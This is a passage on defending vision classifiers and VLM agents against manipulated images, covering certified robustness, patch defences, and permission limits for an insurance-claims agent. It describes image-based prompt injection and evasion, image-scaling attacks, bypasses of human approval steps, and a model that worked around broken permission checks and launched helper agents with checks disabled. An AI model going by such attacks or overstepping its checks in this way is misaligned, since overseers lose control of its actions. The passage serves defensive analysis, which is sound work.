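All these scores come from attacks already tried, and a better attack may appear. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave a method that works with any classifier, however large, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside. RobustBench excludes randomised defences unless they come with proofs, and gives this one as its example of those it accepts.

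The method makes many copies of the picture and adds different random noise to each. A classifier f labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

g(x) = the category c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c)

Here η is the noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the winning category gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the answer:

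R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With two categories, noise of 0.5 and a 90% majority, the runner-up gets 10%, and

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and changing the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the wrong votes lie beyond a flat boundary. With 90% of the cloud on the correct side, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture 0.32 straight towards the boundary reduces the majority from 90% to 74%, and moving it 0.64 ties the vote. If the wrong votes lie anywhere else, the attacker has to move the picture at least as far to tie the vote.

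R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is much stricter than ε when many values change at once. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives a distance of

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

which is 19 times the guaranteed radius. An attacker who stays within 0.64 could change about 417 of the values by eight steps each. If he changed all of them equally, he would have less than half a step for each, which an ordinary 8-bit file can't even store.

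More noise (a larger σ) gives a larger radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, this shows only that the true majority is at least 99.993%, with 99.9% confidence. That caps the radius at 3.8σ in the two-category case. A radius of 12.2 would therefore require a σ of 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues used a σ of at most 1.0 on ImageNet.

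Their classifiers were provably right on 49% of ImageNet pictures for changes of up to 0.5, and on 12% for changes of up to 3. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the first figure to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classification. The proof comes from the vote, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the denoiser, although diffusion models have done badly as filters against informed attackers.

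The vote adds computation to every decision. If a service can classify only 1,000 copies and 900 agree, the true majority may be smaller than 90% because of sampling error. At the same 99.9% confidence, the service can rely on a majority of only about 87%, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56.

### Covering up a patch

A patch such as a sticker can change a pixel from black to white, so a limit on the total change offers little help. But the patch is limited in size, and if a classifier combines many partial views of the picture, a small patch can appear in only some of them.

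Suppose a network classifies a picture of 224 by 224 pixels using squares of 17 by 17 pixels, starting every 8 pixels, for a total of 26 × 26 = 676 squares. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, can overlap at most six squares in each direction, or 36 in total. If each square has one vote, the patch can move at most 36 votes from the correct category to another, which reduces the correct category's lead by at most 72. If that lead is more than 72 votes, no patch of this size can change the result, whatever it looks like.

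Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues used small views of this kind in *PatchGuard* (2021). Their network adds up scores instead of votes, so a few corrupted views could outweigh the rest. To prevent this, they also mask the region with suspiciously strong evidence. But small views often show too little of an object to identify it, and PatchGuard recognised only about 55% of clean pictures on ImageNet.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) works with an ordinary classifier that sees the whole picture. It covers one part of the picture at a time with a mask, positioned so that at least one mask completely hides the patch. If the classifier gives the same answer under every mask, PatchCleanser accepts that answer. If the answers differ, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every possible second mask, one at a time. It accepts a minority answer that no second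 mask changes. If there is none, it returns the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to recognise the clean picture under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means 666 combinations, counting those where both masks are in the same place. If the classifier passes and someone then adds a patch, it still answers correctly whenever a mask hides the patch, with or without a second mask. PatchCleanser therefore rejects any wrong minority answer in the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct answer. So PatchCleanser must return the correct label.

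The table compares the two methods' best certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of images that a method provably classifies correctly wherever the patch is.

| Largest patch, share of picture | PatchGuard | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.3% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 26.0% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 19.7% | 59.0% |

With the 2% setting, PatchCleanser recognised 83.9% of clean pictures, so the protection reduced ordinary accuracy only a little. But it has to run the classifier many times on each picture. PatchCURE, a later method from the same group, combines small views with masking so that engineers can give up some certified accuracy for speed.

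These results assume a single patch and a known limit on its size. Neither assumption necessarily holds for a camera on a car. Suppose the camera takes pictures of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels over an angle of 60 degrees. A printed square 40 cm across covers 0.9% of the picture from 5 metres away but 2.4% from 3 metres, so the 2% guarantee no longer applies once the car gets that close. The graffiti-like attack on a stop sign used several stickers, which would also break the assumption of a single patch. The defender can allow for larger patches or more of them, but then the masks hide more of the picture and the classifier passes the test less often.

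### Outside the stated set

A guarantee applies to the picture that the system receives, and the system never receives the original. If the ivory seller alters his photograph enough for the smoothed classifier to label it "resin", the classifier may also certify that no further small change would affect the label. This certificate would be valid, but it would not show that the label is right.

Many harmless-looking changes also exceed the budgets in this section. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt by one pixel can exceed all of them, as can a change in the weather. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model in RobustBench scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, because Croce and colleagues note that such training helps on average across many kinds of degradation. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*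 (2026), which tested VLMs on natural image variation, found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases.

AdvXL was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, and it scored 71.0% against attacks of that kind. It scored 46.7% against attacks that instead limit the sum of all the changes, a limit that favours large changes to a few pixels.

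These guarantees fit readable text less well. PatchCleanser's proof would cover a small enough written label on an apple, because the label is a patch, but the proof applies to models that choose one class from a fixed list. A VLM writes sentences, and two correct descriptions of the same picture may share hardly any words, so a vote over noisy or masked copies doesn't carry over directly. Proving that the model reads a sign correctly also doesn't establish whether it should obey the sign.

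An attacker can also change the scene rather than the pixels. Brown and colleagues' patch made a classifier label a banana as a toaster, but an attacker could instead put a real toaster on the table and hide most of the banana behind it. The ivory seller could photograph his carving in a bowl of resin beads. If the filter labels the photo "resin", it has recognised something that is in the picture, and there is no perturbation for a certificate to rule out.

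## How can a system that must accept strangers' pictures limit the damage?

Even the most robust models still misread many manipulated pictures. An insurer or a marketplace has to accept its customers' photographs and can't wait for a model without this weakness, but it can limit the harm a single mistake does. Browser makers did the same with image decoders, which they sandboxed because they assumed someone would eventually find another flaw.

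The security group OWASP recommends this approach in the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, quotes the advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. OWASP's announcement of the list (2026) calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

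### A claim for a broken watch

Suppose a household insurer lets an AI agent handle claims. A customer drops a watch, photographs it and uploads the picture. The system shrinks the photograph and passes it to a VLM, which identifies the watch, estimates its price and assesses the damage. The same model then looks up the policy and makes the payment. The insurer allows it to pay up to €20,000 per claim, read the files of all 200,000 customers and send emails.

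A dishonest customer could attack this system by evasion or by prompt injection, which OWASP's *Input threats* lists separately. For evasion, he could photograph a broken €50 watch and perturb the picture so that the model identifies the watch as a €10,000 Rolex, much as researchers did with shopping assistants.

To attempt prompt injection, he could put an instruction in the picture, perhaps one that becomes legible only when the system shrinks the image. If the agent followed the instruction, it might pay him the full €20,000 or email him other customers' files. Leaking those files could easily cost the insurer more than paying a claim for a watch.

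He could also photograph a friend's broken Rolex. No defence against manipulated pictures would help, so the insurer also needs ordinary fraud checks, such as proof of purchase.

### Limiting what the agent can do

NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. They can then use several models with different permissions, or let a model interact with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface.

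The insurer can have one model read the photograph, with access to nothing else. The model fills in a form with two fields: the watch, chosen from a list of 2,000, and the damage, on a scale from 1 to 5. An ordinary program then looks up the price and the policy. There are 10,000 possible forms, and none of them contains an instruction or an email address. An instruction planted in the photograph could still make the model choose the wrong watch, but it could not make the system send anyone's files.

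This protection weakens if the form has a comments field that another model reads, because the first model may copy the planted instruction into it. Chang and colleagues noticed this problem with their own safeguard for agents. Pictures with text claiming that the task was already complete remained a threat, because the text worked as an ordinary prompt injection once a model transcribed it.

The form does not prevent evasion, since "Rolex, damage 5" is a valid entry. To limit that loss, the insurer can require one of its employees to approve a payment before the system makes it. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. That would have helped in its calendar demonstration, where the user was the victim, but here the user who uploads the picture is the attacker and will confirm the payment.

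Having employees approve every claim would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the insurer might require their approval only for payments above €500. The table shows the worst damage one manipulated picture could cause, assuming the Rolex is the most expensive watch on the list. Each row includes the measures in the rows above it.

| Measure added | Largest false payment | Other customers' files at risk |
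|---|---|---|
| None | €20,000 | 199,999 |
| Agent can open only the claimant's file and can't send emails | €20,000 | 0 |
| Model that reads the picture can only fill in the form | €10,000 | 0 |
| Employee approves payments above €500 | €500, or more if the employee makes a mistake | 0 |

None of these measures makes the model harder to deceive. They also don't stop a customer from making ten false claims of €499 each, so the insurer needs a limit on the total it pays a customer without review.

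The employee must also look at the photograph. An employee who sees only "Rolex, damage 5, €10,000" has no reason to object, but would probably notice the plastic strap if the picture appeared next to the model's answer. If 6% of 10,000 monthly claims exceed €500, employees have 600 to review, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. Nearly all of those claims will be honest, so employees may well start approving them without looking closely.

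The consent step should run in ordinary code that the model can't change, because a step that depends on the model's cooperation is weak protection. Trail of Bits reports bypassing the human approval step in three agent platforms and running its own commands through them. Models may also get around such checks without an attacker. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the documentation for two Anthropic models, describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks to finish a task and, in rare cases (fewer than 0.01%), launching helper agents with the checks disabled.

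### Showing people what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends defending against image-scaling attacks by limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking pictures at all. It advises against simply looking for the safest scaling method, because the attacks are not limited to common methods.

Phones often take photographs 4,000 pixels wide, so the insurer's app would have to shrink them before uploading. This is safe even on the attacker's own phone, because the insurer stores only the small picture and the employee sees the same picture that the model receives. But the insurer's size limit has to match the size the model uses. If the insurer accepts pictures 1,000 pixels wide and the model's provider then shrinks them to 336, an attacker can still exploit the second reduction.

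If a service must shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user a preview of what the model receives, even in tools that work only through typed commands. In the claims system, the preview would again have to go to an employee. It would expose an instruction that appears only at the smaller size and could reveal that shrinking had removed an important detail. It would not expose the perturbed picture of the watch, which looks like a cheap watch to a person at either size.

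Trail of Bits gives no measurements for either recommendation. The argument for them is mostly logical, since an attack that depends on a difference between two pictures fails if there is only one. For services that keep shrinking pictures, smoothing and area scaling have better experimental support, but neither stopped the newer attacks that hide large letters in fine texture.

### Getting a second opinion

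A system can also compare several pictures, sensors or models before it acts. A car already receives many frames of every sign, and some cars are accidentally protected because they remember a sign they detected only briefly. The insurer could ask for photographs from three angles, but the customer could alter all three.

It could also show the picture to a second model and send the claim to an employee if the two disagree. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistake:

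P(picture fools both) = P(it fools A) × P(it fools B, given that it fools A)

Suppose a perturbed picture has a 40% chance of fooling each of two models, A and B. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both 16% of the time. If a picture that fools A also fools B 80% of the time, it fools both 32% of the time, and adding B stops only a fifth of the attacks that fool A. The 32% figure is probably more realistic, because attackers often design perturbations to mislead several encoders at once. NIST similarly warns that models used to monitor other models for harmful inputs and outputs may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

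According to NIST, adding another kind of input, such as text alongside an image, doesn't necessarily make a model more robust either, even when the inputs contain some of the same information. An attack on the image alone can succeed although the other input is correct, and training on ordinary data doesn't seem to fix this. Researchers have also developed efficient ways to attack several inputs at once.

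This evidence concerns single models that process all their inputs together. The insurer would do better to have a separate program compare the model's answer with something the customer can't edit, such as the jeweller's record of the sale. A perturbation that makes the model classify a cheap watch as a Rolex has no effect on that record. The comparison would also catch the borrowed Rolex, but it would delay honest customers who bought their watches at a flea market.

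### Making the model describe the picture

Zhang and colleagues suggest encouraging models to explain their reasoning, because a detailed answer can reveal that the model perceived something else. An attacker who controls the question can prevent this. In the painkiller test, Grok's long answer had revealed the attack, but adding a request to answer in one sentence removed the explanation and left the false verdict.

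In the claims system, the insurer writes the question, so it can require the model to describe the strap, the dial and any writing on it. An employee could then compare the description with the photograph, but nobody would read the description for claims below the €500 threshold.

Describing an image, without any further check, can make a system more vulnerable to planted writing. Chang and colleagues' safeguard has an agent list the writing in a scene and judge whether to follow it before planning, and they tested these two steps separately. The table shows how often three of the agents followed misleading and helpful writing.

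| Steps added | GPT-4o, misleading / helpful | Gemini 2.5 Pro, misleading / helpful | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misleading / helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% / 65.0% | 5.5% / 45.3% | 11.5% / 9.3% |
| Listing only | 2.4% / 70.7% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 29.1% / 28.3% |
| Judging only | 1.8% / 97.0% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Both | 0.7% / 99.0% | 0.7% / 100.0% | 3.3% / 98.0% |

The two steps, listing and judging, worked well only together. With listing alone, Gemini followed misleading writing more than six times as often as before, presumably because the list drew its attention to instructions it would otherwise have ignored. With judging alone, Gemini and Claude ignored nearly all writing, including genuine warnings.

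The combination was much less effective against perturbations calculated from a model's own weights. On an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, the safeguard reduced the rate at which the agent adopted the attacker's plan from 85% to 94% of cases to 34% to 56%. Simple JPEG compression reduced it to 3% to 8%, but such filters have a poor record against attackers who plan for them. Chang and colleagues argue that their safeguard makes adaptive attacks harder because an attacker has to deceive both the listing and the judging step. This is plausible, but the same model performs both steps, so errors in the two may not be independent.

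### Signed photographs

The insurer could also check where a photograph came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture. The camera computes a hash H, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs it with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(picture, history))

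Anyone who has the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the picture. An editing program that supports the standard adds its changes to the history and signs the new version. If the customer perturbs the photograph in any other program, the old signature no longer fits.

People who check such a history have to trust every editing program to record its changes honestly. VerITAS, a system that Datta, Chen and Boneh presented in 2025, replaces this trust with a mathematical proof. Whoever publishes an edited picture x′ also publishes a proof that an original x exists for which

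x′ = g(x), and the camera's signature fits x

Here g is a stated edit, such as cropping or shrinking. The proof doesn't reveal the original, so a newspaper could crop a bystander out of a photograph and still show that the rest came from a real camera. Zhang and colleagues mention such cryptographic checks as a hypothetical way to authenticate images.

Signatures would help the insurer only if it refused unsigned pictures, since an attacker can delete a signature. This policy would prevent customers from perturbing a picture after taking it, but it would also exclude honest customers whose phones don't sign photographs.

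He could still print a manipulated picture and photograph the print, or put a printed patch or a written instruction next to the watch. The camera's signature would be valid, because the camera did take that photograph. But the attack would have to still work after printing and photography, which usually requires a more visible change, so an employee would have a better chance of noticing it.

### What official bodies ask for

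NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. It asks researchers to test defences with strong adaptive attacks and recommends combining defences against manipulated inputs with ordinary software security. It deliberately does not say how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system given the risks.

OWASP's list is also voluntary, and its 2026 edition is the first to use recorded incidents. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases counted for one quarter. Prompt injection ranked first, though it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. Its entry now covers attacks through images, audio and video.

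The list attributes this gap to successful defences, which leave fewer attacks to record. That may be true of prompt injection in text, but it is a poor explanation for pictures, because Invicti describes hidden instructions in images, audio and video as mostly undefended. Few recorded incidents could also mean that attackers rarely use pictures, or that victims don't recognise the attacks. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Here the vote and the incidents agreed, which supports limiting permissions first.

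Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify how large a manipulation a system must withstand or what share of attacks may succeed, so providers have to decide what level is appropriate, with the help of technical standards.

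These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built as a safety component into products that EU safety law already covers.

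The watch insurer may never have to comply with Article 15. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that the list exempts systems that detect financial fraud. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A program that checks photographs of broken watches probably falls outside it, so the insurer's main reason to protect the system would be to limit its own losses.

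The official advice on permissions and consent gives no figures for how many image attacks it would stop. Such figures matter less for strict permission limits than for a filter, because an agent that can't send email can't leak files by email, whatever the picture contains. Consent and human review need much more testing because they depend on how people behave.

### What developers publish

Some developers publish their own tests. Anthropic, for example, includes results on prompt injection in the system cards that accompany its models. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and it also tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 for resistance to prompt injection. According to the review of the Mythos 5.1 card, the model has improved at resisting instructions in outside content but is relatively prone to accepting claims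 of authorisation that it can't verify, which an attacker could put in a photograph.

A good overall score on prompt injection is limited evidence that a model handles pictures safely. A model may resist instructions in web pages but follow them in images, as some models did in DeepKeep's test with the code repository, so a buyer needs a separate score for each. The overall score also doesn't measure whether a perturbation can make the model mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex, since a model can make that mistake while following only its user's instructions.

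Outside researchers can report such weaknesses, but they may not get an answer. Zhang and colleagues sent their findings to xAI, the maker of Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to keep them confidential for two months, but received no response.
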